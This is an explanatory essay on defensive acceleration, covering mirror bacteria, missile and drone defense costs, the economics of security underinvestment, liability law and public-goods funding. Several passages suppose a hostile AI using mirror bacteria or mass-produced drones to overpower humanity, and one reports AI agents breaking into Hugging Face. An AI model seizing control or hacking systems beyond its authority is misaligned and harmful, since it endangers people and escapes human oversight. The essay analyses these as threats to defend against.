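Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, think scientists could plausibly do so within a few decades.

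Immune cells recognize bacteria with receptors that fit molecules on the bacteria, as a glove fits a hand. Most of these receptors wouldn't fit mirror-image versions of those molecules. Amoebas might swallow mirror bacteria but fail to digest them, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't reproduce inside them.

Mirror bacteria would also have trouble feeding, since most of the sugars around them would have the wrong handedness. They could live on nutrients that have no handedness, though probably slowly. Even slow growth could be dangerous if almost nothing killed them. If ordinary bacteria double every day but predators and viruses kill half of them, their numbers stay level. A mirror bacterium that divided only every ten days, and whose descendants all survived, would have about 70 billion descendants after a year. In reality, cold, drought and hunger would kill many of them,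 and nobody knows whether they would multiply faster than they died.

Cooper and Sweere point to two inherited disorders that each disable part of the immune system to suggest what infection with mirror bacteria might be like. At least 40% of these patients die despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables. They would lack the tools that ordinary pathogens use to invade the body, but could still enter through a wound.

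### Treating people and treating the environment

Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024) that they could not rule out mirror bacteria causing deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. The paper and its accompanying technical report concluded that countermeasures might protect some people but probably wouldn't stop the bacteria from spreading through the environment.

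Some antibiotics have no handedness and should still work against mirror bacteria. But antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to clear the remaining bacteria, and it might not respond to mirror ones. mRNA vaccines would fail because the recipient's cells would make the natural form of the protein instead of the mirror form, though other kinds of vaccine might work. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports that antibiotics bind less well to mirror targets, though this result comes from computer models rather than tests on cells.

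Filters, far-UVC lamps and chlorine should still work against mirror bacteria because none of them depends on molecular handedness. Buterin's clean buildings would therefore give some protection indoors, but not in open environments such as forests. Cooper and Sweere think engineered predators might clear mirror bacteria from small areas, but they compare removing the bacteria from a whole environment to removing "ink dropped in water".

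High-security laboratories reduce the chance of escape but do not eliminate it. Cooper and Sweere cite a study that recorded about 70 human-caused exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidental. Health officials can usually contain an ordinary pathogen after such an accident, but a single escape of mirror bacteria might cause permanent damage.

### How convincing the warning is

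Cooper helped write the 2024 paper, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which focuses on these risks. Their primer is therefore a clear statement of the case for caution, but not an independent check on it. Their evidence comes from mirror molecules, immune disorders and invasive species because no mirror bacteria exist to study.

Mirror organisms once looked safe because of their mismatch with ordinary life. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that Ed Regis and George Church, in their book *Regenesis*, imagined a contained form of biology that would not affect other life.

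Skeptics have mostly questioned how urgent the danger is and what would be lost through caution. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that people should not confuse research on such molecules with attempts to create a mirror organism. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* notes that much of the discussion has focused on dangers, and also considers the opportunities. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a Japanese symposium where one speaker predicted economic gains from new drugs, materials such as mirror silk, and antibodies that enzymes can't break down.

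Many of these products would need only mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from the American genomics institute JCVI, recommends continuing research on the molecules but halting efforts to create mirror life. Adamala used to work toward mirror cells. According to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, she and her co-authors would reconsider if evidence emerged that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger. Halting the work until then seems right even if the danger is quite unlikely, because society would give up little by waiting and might not be able to reverse a mistake.

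Buterin is probably right that mirror bacteria would not bring sudden victory, since they would need time to spread. But an AI doesn't eat or have an immune system, so it could wait while they spread. The risk of partial failure would deter it only if it still needed people, for example to run its power stations.

### What it costs to stop a missile

Military planners compare attack and defense with the cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's cost to stop one more weapon divided by the attacker's cost to add it. If the ratio is well above 1, an attacker with a similar budget can overwhelm the defense by building more weapons.

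A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. For 20 to 30 of those minutes, its warhead would coast through space. A light foil balloon follows the same path there as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. The attacker can hide the warhead inside one balloon and release many empty ones.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) assesses whether the United States could stop even one to ten North Korean missiles. Its expert panel judged current capabilities low and likely to remain so for 15 years. The main American system has 44 interceptors that cost about $70 million each, and operators would fire four or five at every object that might be a warhead. If one missile released a warhead and ten convincing balloons, firing four interceptors at each of the 11 objects would use up all 44, at a cost of about $3.1 billion.

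Destroying a missile while its engines are still burning avoids the decoys, but leaves only three to five minutes to hit it. Interceptors in orbit could be close enough to reach it in time, but they are the most expensive part of Golden Dome, the national missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system matching his order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

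TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* explains CBO's estimate for the space layer, which assumes that 20 interceptors must always be within reach of the launch sites, two for each of ten missiles. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so this takes 7,800 interceptors, or 390 in orbit for every one within reach. Each lasts about five years, so the government would have to launch roughly 30,000 over two decades. CBO estimates that the layer would cost $743 billion in total.

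That comes to about $74 billion for each missile in a salvo of ten. North Korea doesn't publish what its missiles cost, but even at an implausibly high $1 billion each, the cost-exchange ratio would be 74 to 1. This somewhat overstates the defender's disadvantage because the satellites could also engage later salvos, though an attacker could avoid this by launching everything at once. CBO says only that the system could engage ten missiles, not that it would stop them all. *Cost estimate for Golden Dome missile defense system balloons to $1.2 trillion* quotes CBO's warning that "no defense works perfectly every time". Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have.

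### The case for a limited shield

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, rejects the large estimates. According to WMUK's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), he told lawmakers that outside groups simply multiply the cost of older systems. He puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that the first stage has the narrower aim of deterring a strike on the country's leaders or a limited attack by a rogue state. The two estimates are therefore probably for different systems.

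Guetlein has also said that he won't put space interceptors into production if they aren't affordable, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*. Two MIT researchers argue in Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (2026) that using the interceptors against warheads in midcourse as well would bring back the decoy problem. Funding is also uncertain. Giltner's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* reports that Senate appropriators cut the program's request for fiscal year 2027 from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion.

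A limited missile shield could still be valuable if it stopped one accidental launch, since a single warhead could kill a million people. But rivals respond to a shield long before it works well, and if they respond by building more warheads, the shield can leave its owner less safe. The American Physical Society links US missile defense to new Russian weapons designed to evade it, and notes that China appears to be building hundreds of missile silos.

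Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 shows how much the acceptable failure rate for missile defense depends on the weapon. Of about 120 ballistic missiles, half failed on their own, and Israel and the United States intercepted perhaps 60–80% of the rest. About ten warheads hit their targets and did little damage, but the same number of nuclear warheads would have caused a catastrophe.

### Drones, and where defense has become cheaper

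The Shahed is an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia now builds in large numbers. Estimates of its cost usually range from $20,000 to $50,000. A Patriot interceptor used to shoot one down costs about $4 million, or 80 to 200 times as much. Interceptor stocks are also limited. Military Times' *Trump’s Golden Dome missile shield estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that the United States must replenish its Patriot and THAAD interceptors after the war with Iran, which could delay Golden Dome.

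Ukraine has reversed this ratio for some attacks by ramming Shaheds with small interceptor drones that cost about $2,500 each. If a Shahed costs $35,000, the exchange favors the defender as long as more than one interceptor in 14 hits. This calculation leaves out the cost of radar and crews. Russia has responded with faster, jet-powered drones. Ukraine also uses guns and jamming. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones, including decoys, and Ukraine's air force reported stopping 747, a failure rate that a country can survive for years.

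Smaller drones shift the cost ratio back toward the attacker. Many of those at the front cost around $500, so a $2,500 interceptor costs five times as much as its target. Jamming is cheaper, but it doesn't affect drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable. Soldiers therefore hang nets over roads, a simple form of hardening that works even if nobody has spotted the drone.

Mosquito-sized weapons would be harder to detect, but screens and sealed doors could stop many of them at once. Their tiny batteries would also limit their range, so something larger would have to carry them close to their targets. Buterin's idea of a symmetrical defense, with small drones fighting small drones, is vulnerable to a concentrated attack. If both sides have a million drones and the defender spreads them across a thousand towns, the attacker can send all of its drones to one town and outnumber the defenders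 there by a thousand to one. The attacker would still need time to repeat this everywhere, which supports Buterin's doubt about a sudden victory. But an AI that already controlled most of the world's factories could build enough drones to attack every town at once.

### Diseases that clean air misses

Some biological attacks wouldn't travel through indoor air at all.

| Route | Example | Main defenses | Weakness |
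|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Ebola | Gloves, isolation, disinfection | Someone has to touch the patient |
| Food | In 1984 a cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars and made 751 people ill | Inspection, cooking, recalls | Many kitchens are open to strangers |
| Water | In 1993 a parasite in Milwaukee's water made about 400,000 people ill | Filters, ultraviolet light | Chlorine barely affects this parasite |
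| Insects | Malaria, dengue | Screens, nets, insecticide | Insects evolve resistance |
| Crops | In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US corn harvest | Resistant and varied crops | Farmers often plant nearly identical crops |

Contaminated food or water usually harms people in a limited area, and officials can stop the exposure once they find the source. Crop disease is more worrying because it spreads by itself, and a few cereals supply much of the world's food. The 1970 fungus did so much damage because most American corn had inherited the same vulnerability to it, much as many computers can share the same software flaw.

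### Why the attacker stays ahead

A defender has to cover every place and moment an attacker could choose. Keeping one satellite within reach of a launch therefore requires 390 in orbit. Mirror bacteria would be nearly impossible to remove for the same reason, since they could survive in one untreated pond and spread again.

Defenders also can't redesign some of the targets. Nobody can give eight billion people or every wild plant a new immune system, or move a city out of a missile's way. By contrast, programmers can rewrite old software, though owners may take years to install the new version.

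High unit costs are the easiest disadvantage for defenders to remove, as Ukraine's interceptors show. They persist in defense against long-range missiles because a decoy balloon will probably always cost less than the interceptors used against it. More spending on both sides doesn't solve this problem because an attacker can keep adding balloons, unlike in software, where a program has a limited number of bugs.

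### Where restraint has to carry the weight

If defenders can't close a pathway, safety depends on whether anyone uses it. Restraint is most promising for mirror bacteria because nobody has made them yet, doing so would take rare skills, and they could kill their makers. Funders can refuse to pay for such projects, and suppliers can question unusual orders before anyone gets close to succeeding.

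Nuclear missiles already exist, so restraining them means relying on deterrence and agreed limits, sometimes on defenses as well as weapons. From 1972 to 2002, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet (later Russian) missile defenses to prevent a race between defenses and offensive missiles. Drones are much harder to prohibit because many factories can make them and they have many peaceful uses. Most drone attacks today cause damage that a society can survive.

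A prohibition doesn't bind a secret laboratory or a hostile AI, and it weakens as the necessary skills become common. Enforcement also fits awkwardly with d/acc. Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to those that hunt every wolf, partly because he fears that a powerful AI could take over a central system of surveillance. But he doesn't reject all prohibitions, since he supports a treaty on the most advanced AI hardware. A ban on creating mirror organisms could be similarly narrow, because inspectors would need to watch only a few specialized lines of research. That requires far less power than monitoring everyone who works in biology.

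## Economics: why hardening is underfunded and which policies change that

Many of the defenses described so far already exist, but few people buy them. Air filters are widely sold, yet few of the care homes in the AFRI-c trial had been using one. Owners normally compare the price of protection with the losses they would suffer without it. Those losses may be only a small part of what everyone would lose in an attack.

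### Why owners buy too little protection

Much of the benefit of hardening goes to people who don't pay for it. LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each transmitter makes stealing any car a little riskier. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) cites a study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, which found that in high-crime areas an extra LoJack could bring society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost, and that the buyer received less than a tenth of the benefit. An air filter in a classroom also protects the pupils' grandparents.

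Buyers also can't see how well a product protects them. Suppose one company sells an internet-connected lock for $100, and another spends an extra $20 per lock on careful software. The two locks look the same in the shop, so most people buy the cheaper one, and the careful company loses money until it cuts the extra spending. Air is no easier to judge, since air full of virus may smell fresh.

A company can't lose more than it is worth. If a biotech company worth $50 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leaking a pathogen that would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $50,000. It would therefore refuse to pay $100,000 a year for equipment that halved the risk, although the equipment would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year.

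People also tend to ignore catastrophes they have never experienced. If a disaster happens once in 200 years on average, a manager who stays in the job for ten years has a 95% chance of never seeing it. Money spent on preventing it will look wasted every year it doesn't happen. An irrecoverable failure is the extreme case, because nobody can learn from it afterward.

### When one firm's safety depends on another's

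In 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bag containing it had come from another airline, so careful checks on the bags Pan Am accepted from its own passengers would not have found it. Kunreuther and Heal modeled this problem.

Two firms each decide whether to pay for protection. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of suffering a direct attack, which would cost it 1,000. A firm with an unprotected partner also has a 10% chance of being attacked through that partner. Protection costs 190 and stops direct attacks, but not attacks through the partner. A firm can suffer the loss only once. The table shows one firm's expected cost.

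| | Partner protects | Partner doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects | 190 | 290 |
| Firm doesn't protect | 200 | 280 |

If the partner protects, paying 190 for protection saves the firm 200, so it is worth buying. If the partner doesn't protect, protection saves only 180, because one time in ten the attack arrives through the partner anyway. That is less than the 190 it costs, so neither firm wants to protect alone. The situation is stable whether both firms protect or neither does, so they can get stuck at a cost of 280 each when they could each be paying 190.

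A subsidy of 11 to one firm is enough to change this. Protection then costs that firm 179, so it buys protection whatever its partner does. The partner now saves 200 by protecting itself, so it buys protection without a subsidy. Economists call this tipping, and *Supermodularity and Tipping* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2006) applies it to computer security. Requiring protection or taxing unprotected firms 11 would have the same effect.

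Tipping is harder on a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With ten unprotected partners, a firm escapes infection from all of them only 35% of the time, so protection saves it 70 instead of the 200 it would save if they were all protected. With fifty unprotected partners, protection saves about 1. If protection costs 190, a regulator would have to persuade ten firms in a group of 11 before the last one joined voluntarily, but if the price fell to 100, persuading four would be enough for the rest to join. Cheaper defenses therefore spread more easily, because fewer firms need help and the firms that do need it need less.

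The model is pessimistic because it assumes that protection does nothing against an infected partner. A memory-safe program blocks an out-of-bounds read no matter who triggers it, so its owner benefits even if everyone else is careless. Hardening each machine from the inside should therefore be easier to sell than defenses at the edge of the network.

A building's owner has less reason to filter its air if filters in other buildings have already made an outbreak unlikely. This resembles vaccination, where Kunreuther and Heal explain that each person has less reason to get vaccinated if everyone else already has. A temporary subsidy can tip a computer network into lasting protection, but clean air probably needs a permanent rule or permanent funding.

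### How large the gap is

Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify for free, provides the clearest evidence of underfunding. Before the Heartbleed flaw became known, OpenSSL protected a large share of the world's websites but received only about $2,000 a year in donations. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024) that rewriting the most widely used open-source code from scratch would cost about $4 billion, while the total would be $8.8 trillion if every company that uses it had to write its own version. The second figure overstates the code's value, since many companies would buy a substitute or do without, but the value still far exceeds the cost.

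MacNaughton and colleagues (2015) estimated that doubling the ventilation rate in American offices would cost less than $40 per worker per year and raise each worker's productivity by $6,500. They extrapolated the gain from scores on cognitive tests, which is a weak basis for a salary figure. Even a gain one-fiftieth as large would be more than three times the cost. Employers would receive most of this benefit, so they seem to forgo it because they can't see it.

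Underinvestment in computer security is harder to measure. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under fairly general assumptions, a firm should spend no more than about 37% of its expected loss on security, because any further spending would cost more than the losses it prevented. Low spending therefore doesn't prove that a firm has made a mistake. But their calculation counts only the firm's own losses, so a firm could follow it and still spend far too little from society's point of view.

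### Making someone pay for the damage

Buterin's preferred remedy is legal liability. In *d/acc* he considers applying it to the people who use an AI, the companies that offer it as a service and the developers who build it. He thinks users have the best incentives because they decide what the AI does. But many users are too poor to pay for a catastrophe, so he would also accept liability for the companies. His more original proposal is to make the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over liable for the harm it does with that equipment.

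In the model, liability solves the problem completely. If an unprotected firm has to compensate its partner for any attack it passes on, protecting costs 190 whatever the partner does, and not protecting costs 280 or 300, so both firms protect. But a court would have to establish where the attack came from, and the liable firm would need enough money to pay. In 2002, Kunreuther and Heal knew of no case in which a court had made a firm pay for another firm's losses because it had not invested in protection.

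The main objection is that owner liability can punish victims. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the agents had used Hugging Face's servers to attack a hospital, Buterin's rule could have made the company liable for the damage. A fairer version would hold owners liable only if they had neglected reasonable precautions, such as installing a patch that had been available for months. This would weaken the incentive to do more than the minimum, but would spare small organizations from ruin after an attack that nobody could have stopped.

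No major jurisdiction seems to have adopted owner liability for AI hijacking. American proposals concentrate on the people who build or run the AI. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a Senate bill that would hold people liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American courts already have a suitable doctrine, which lets them make people who carry out extremely dangerous activities, such as blasting, pay for the harm however careful they were.

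Courts have barely begun to test these ideas. *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, in the Indian Express, lists several actions from one week in autumn 2026. Among them, a California nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Florida's attorney general sought to block OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval of its safety measures. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October, while a leading center-right member said the EU's existing AI Act was enough.

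Developer liability gives AI companies a reason to control their agents, but it doesn't give a waterworks a reason to replace its old controllers. A waterworks that expected full compensation might even have less reason to replace them. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI moved closer to Buterin's position by asking governments to require developers, service providers and users to secure the systems they control. This duty would apply whether or not anyone was harmed.

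Such duties are necessary because liability is useless after an irrecoverable failure, when there may be no court and nobody to sue. Buterin also concedes that liability doesn't apply to armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI. Lawsuits over small incidents could still push firms to fix weaknesses that would matter in a large one.

### What European law requires

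The European Union has gone furthest in turning software security into a legal duty, through two laws that take effect in stages.

| Date | Law | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents |
| December 9, 2026 | Revised Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective software are liable for harm to consumers |
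| December 11, 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | New products must meet security requirements |

In December 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act mostly requires reporting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Reporting helps defenders interrupt attacks but doesn't make a device harder to break into.

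The 2027 requirements do harden products. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists making products secure by design as one of the law's main aims. Manufacturers will also have to deal with newly found flaws for a support period, normally at least five years, and tell buyers when it ends. Knowing the end date should help buyers choose between products that look the same, such as two locks.

The law does little for equipment that people already own. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, products sold before December 11, 2027 generally don't have to meet the security requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later. A factory controller bought in 2026 could therefore run for 20 years without meeting them. The duty to handle flaws also ends when support for a product ends, though the reporting duty continues.

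Awareness of the law is also low. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by the Linux Foundation's research arm and the Open Source Security Foundation in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with it, more than the year before. Greenbone sells security software, so it benefits from alarming its readers, but it didn't run the survey. The law is too new for anyone to know whether it reduces attacks.

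The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including cloud services and AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Courts consider security when deciding whether a product was defective. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update, and can't reduce its liability by blaming the hacker who exploited the flaw, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

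This is a strong incentive for makers of consumer software but a weak one for companies that sell to industry. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for purely financial losses or for property they use only for work. A power company whose control system was hijacked couldn't use the directive to sue the supplier, though a customer physically injured in the resulting blackout might be able to.

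National governments also have to write the directive into their own laws. Baird (2026) found that as of September, three member states had finished and twelve more had drafts. Germany published its law on October 27 (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). In countries that miss the deadline, victims generally can't use the directive itself to sue a private company. Britain is further behind, with a consultation on similar rules open until January 2027.

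The directive excludes free software that people write outside any business, so a volunteer doesn't risk bankruptcy by sharing code. But a company that builds the volunteer's code into a commercial product may be liable for its defects. This division of risk is sensible because it gives the company a reason to pay for the code's upkeep.

### Rules for air

Building codes have long dealt with a similar problem. Kunreuther and Heal note that a collapsing building harms people besides its owner, which partly justifies requiring owners to build for earthquakes and storms. Unlike ASHRAE's voluntary standard, most ventilation codes don't set clean-air targets for preventing infection, and they mainly apply to new or heavily renovated buildings.

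*Mandating indoor air quality for public buildings* (2024), by Lidia Morawska and colleagues, proposes legal limits that inspectors could check with cheap sensors. One is a minimum ventilation rate of 14 liters per second per person. In a 200-cubic-meter classroom with 25 people, that is about 6 air changes an hour, several times the one or two that critics estimated for the care-home filters. Another is a limit on carbon dioxide. People breathe it out, so a wall meter would show anyone whether the ventilation was adequate.

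Filters and far-UVC lamps don't remove carbon dioxide, so inspectors would have to credit them separately. The randomized trials have found little benefit from weaker air cleaning, so a government should also hesitate to require lamps in every building. It could start by requiring carbon dioxide meters everywhere and stronger equipment in a few hundred schools and hospitals chosen at random, which would give regulators the evidence they lack on whether the stronger equipment works.

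### Buying the first million

Governments can also create a market by being the first customer. In the early 1960s the US government bought almost every integrated circuit sold, mainly for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968 the average price had fallen from about $50 to less than $3, and private buyers made up most of the market. The early orders let factories gain experience before most private buyers could afford the chips, though prices would probably have fallen anyway.

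CHERI processors need something similar. Few customers ask for large ones because nobody sells them, so chipmakers don't produce them. Governments paid for the prototypes, but research grants end once the prototype works. If governments promised, for example, to buy only CHERI controllers for public waterworks after 2030, manufacturers would have a reason to continue development.

In an advance market commitment, donors promise, before a product is ready, to buy it if it works. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received a higher price at first and agreed to keep supplying the vaccines cheaply afterward. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that more than 150 million children received the vaccines, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The vaccines were already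 close to completion, so the program shows that a commitment can expand supply, but not that it can lead to an invention.

Far-UVC lamps fit this description well, since the technology exists but still lacks proof and factories. A government could promise to buy ten million lamps at $300 each if a large randomized trial showed that they cut infections by at least 30%. It would pay the $3 billion only if the lamps met that target, and manufacturers would have a strong reason to fund the trial.

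### Why insurance doesn't fill the gap

In principle, insurers reward hardening by charging careful owners less. Nineteenth-century American mill owners founded mutual insurance companies that inspected members' factories for fire risks and charged low premiums for the safe ones.

Insurance discounts for hardening work poorly when attacks spread between firms. An insurer normally pays for its own customer's losses, whoever caused them, so it gives the customer a discount for being less likely to suffer an attack, but not for being less likely to pass one on. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a single insurer covering everyone would reward both, because it would pay for all the losses. A compulsory public scheme could do the same.

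Insurers also avoid losses large enough to bankrupt them. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its members' cyber policies to exclude certain large state-backed attacks. Insurance can make ordinary break-ins less common, but it gives little reason to prepare for the catastrophes that d/acc is mainly meant to prevent.

### How d/acc would fund open defenses

Buterin wants much of the technology to be open source so that people can check it and no company controls it. He acknowledges that open-source technology is harder to earn money from, so he has spent years working on new ways to fund public goods (things that benefit many people whether or not they pay).

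Quadratic funding uses many small donations to decide how to divide a large matching fund among projects. A project's ideal total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its individual donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the total is (100 × 1)², or $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the matching fund. A project that gets $100 from one person receives no match. In practice the matching fund is limited, so organizers scale all the matches down. Gitcoin, the best-known platform to use the method, says it has distributed more than $60 million since 2019.

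The formula is vulnerable to cheating, since one person who opens 100 accounts can turn $100 into $10,000. It also favors popular projects. Buterin concedes that projects must campaign heavily, and that an app people see every day gets money while the obscure library it depends on gets none. OpenSSL was such a library before Heartbleed. Another method, in which a small group of experts rewards projects after they have proved useful, reduces the campaigning but favors the experts' friends.

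His newer proposal, deep funding, is meant to find the obscure libraries. Jurors answer narrow questions, such as whether library A or library B contributed more to a program, and by how much. Suppose they give the program's own developers 40% of the credit, A 45% and B 15%. If A owes a third of its value to library C, a $100,000 grant would give $40,000 to the program, $30,000 to A, $15,000 to B and $15,000 to C. There are far too many such questions for jurors to answer them all, so competing AI models answer the rest, and the organizers combine the models that best match the jurors' answers.

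This directs money much better than a popularity contest if the jurors know the software well. But developers could learn to write code that the models overvalue, and a library's contribution to past programs doesn't measure how dangerous a flaw in it would be. Both methods only divide money that someone has already given.

Balvi, Buterin's fund for biological defense, makes grants directly. It grew out of a cryptocurrency donation he made to an Indian Covid relief fund in 2021. The relief fund returned $100 million of it to him for riskier scientific projects. That is a lot for research, but the 1.6 billion far-UVC lamps needed for a tenth of the world's floor space would cost $160 billion even at $100 each. Donors like Buterin can pay for trials, designs and standards, but only governments or ordinary building owners could pay for equipment on that scale.

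### New money from AI companies

AI companies and their foundations have recently become much larger funders. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the pledge had no time frame. In March 2026 the foundation promised at least $1 billion within a year. That is far more than the $7.6 million it gave away in 2024, but the money also has to cover medical research, jobs and community programs. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the resilience program includes preparing for biological threats, but does not say how much the program will receive.

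In September 2026 OpenAI committed another $1 billion to cyberdefense. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company will provide AI tools, training and technical help, first to operators of essential services in the United States and later abroad. These are the right recipients, since small utilities have old equipment and few security staff. But $1 billion worth of OpenAI's own AI may cost the company less than that to provide, and many utilities most need someone to replace a controller.

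OpenAI also gives vetted developers free use of a biology model, through a program that its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes as "defensive acceleration". The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* lists the vaccine coalition CEPI and SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders, among the early partners.

This help is valuable, but it creates a dependence Buterin warned about. If hundreds of utilities rely on one company's model to find and fix their flaws, an error or hidden objective in that model could affect all of them at once. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before the cyberdefense announcement. Utilities could reduce the risk by having a different supplier's model, or a proof checker, review the fixes.

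### Whether mandates fit a decentralized program

Security rules can also entrench large firms. A $200,000 audit would cost a company with $1 million in sales a fifth of its revenue, but would be negligible for a company with $10 billion in sales. If small suppliers leave the market, more buildings and networks will use the same few products and share their flaws. Regulators can limit this by exempting volunteers, as the EU directive does, and by publishing free tests that small firms can run themselves.

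Buterin's other reason for distrusting detailed mandates is that they quickly become outdated. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for AI models costing more than $100 million to train. By January 2025 he thought its focus on training cost was already fragile, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a highly capable model with a reported training cost of only $6 million. He prefers liability because it doesn't require lawmakers to predict the technology, though he warns against imposing it so widely that small innovators fear lawsuits.

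Lawsuits are a poor way to get indoor air cleaned or old industrial controllers secured, because victims can rarely show which room infected them and the worst attack on a controller may leave nobody able to pay for the damage. Some legal requirements therefore seem unavoidable. They fit d/acc best when they specify a result that anyone can measure, such as liters of clean air per person, and let owners choose how to achieve it. Requiring one approved device would be easier to enforce, but every building would then share that device's weaknesses.

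## Case reports and models: the recovery measures that remain

Rules and subsidies won't harden everything, so a program that puts defense first still needs ways to repair damage. Buterin supports local production, self-sufficient settlements, and satellite internet, which still works when someone cuts the cables.

In a post on X in March 2026, Buterin added a political reason for such tools. Bankless' *Vitalik* reports that he asked Ethereum's developers to see themselves as part of a wider effort to build "sanctuary technologies". MEXC's *Beyond DeFi* (2026) describes these as free, open-source tools that let people live, work and communicate despite outside pressure. Part of the aim is to prevent the winner of a struggle from controlling everyone else, and the loser from suffering total defeat. The tools could keep some defeats from becoming permanent, because people who can still communicate,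 earn a living and organize may recover later.

Live Bitcoin News' *Why Vitalik Says Ethereum Must Build Sanctuary Tech Now* (2026) lists some of Buterin's examples of existing technologies that help people, including the satellite network Starlink, the encrypted messaging app Signal, Community Notes, and open AI models that run on people's own computers. These tools offer limited protection. Signal can hide a dissident's messages from the police, but it can't stop them from arresting her. A country that relies on Starlink to stay online during an invasion depends on one company, which can switch the service off.

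### Three layers of defense

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide protection into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, either because some people escape it or because the survivors can rebuild.

These layers don't correspond exactly to hardening, interruption and recovery. For example, clean air in every building is hardening, but in this scheme it mostly strengthens response, because it slows an outbreak that has already begun.

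The chance that a given risk causes extinction is the product of three probabilities:

p = c × g × e

- c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe.
- g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global.
- e is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction.

Suppose c is 10% over the next century, g is 10% and e is 1%. Then p is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Halving any of the three halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which probability they can halve most often, not which they can cut by the most percentage points. Reducing e from 1% to 0.5% prevents as much extinction risk as reducing c from 10% to 5%. (Reducing c also spares people many lesser catastrophes, which p doesn't count.)

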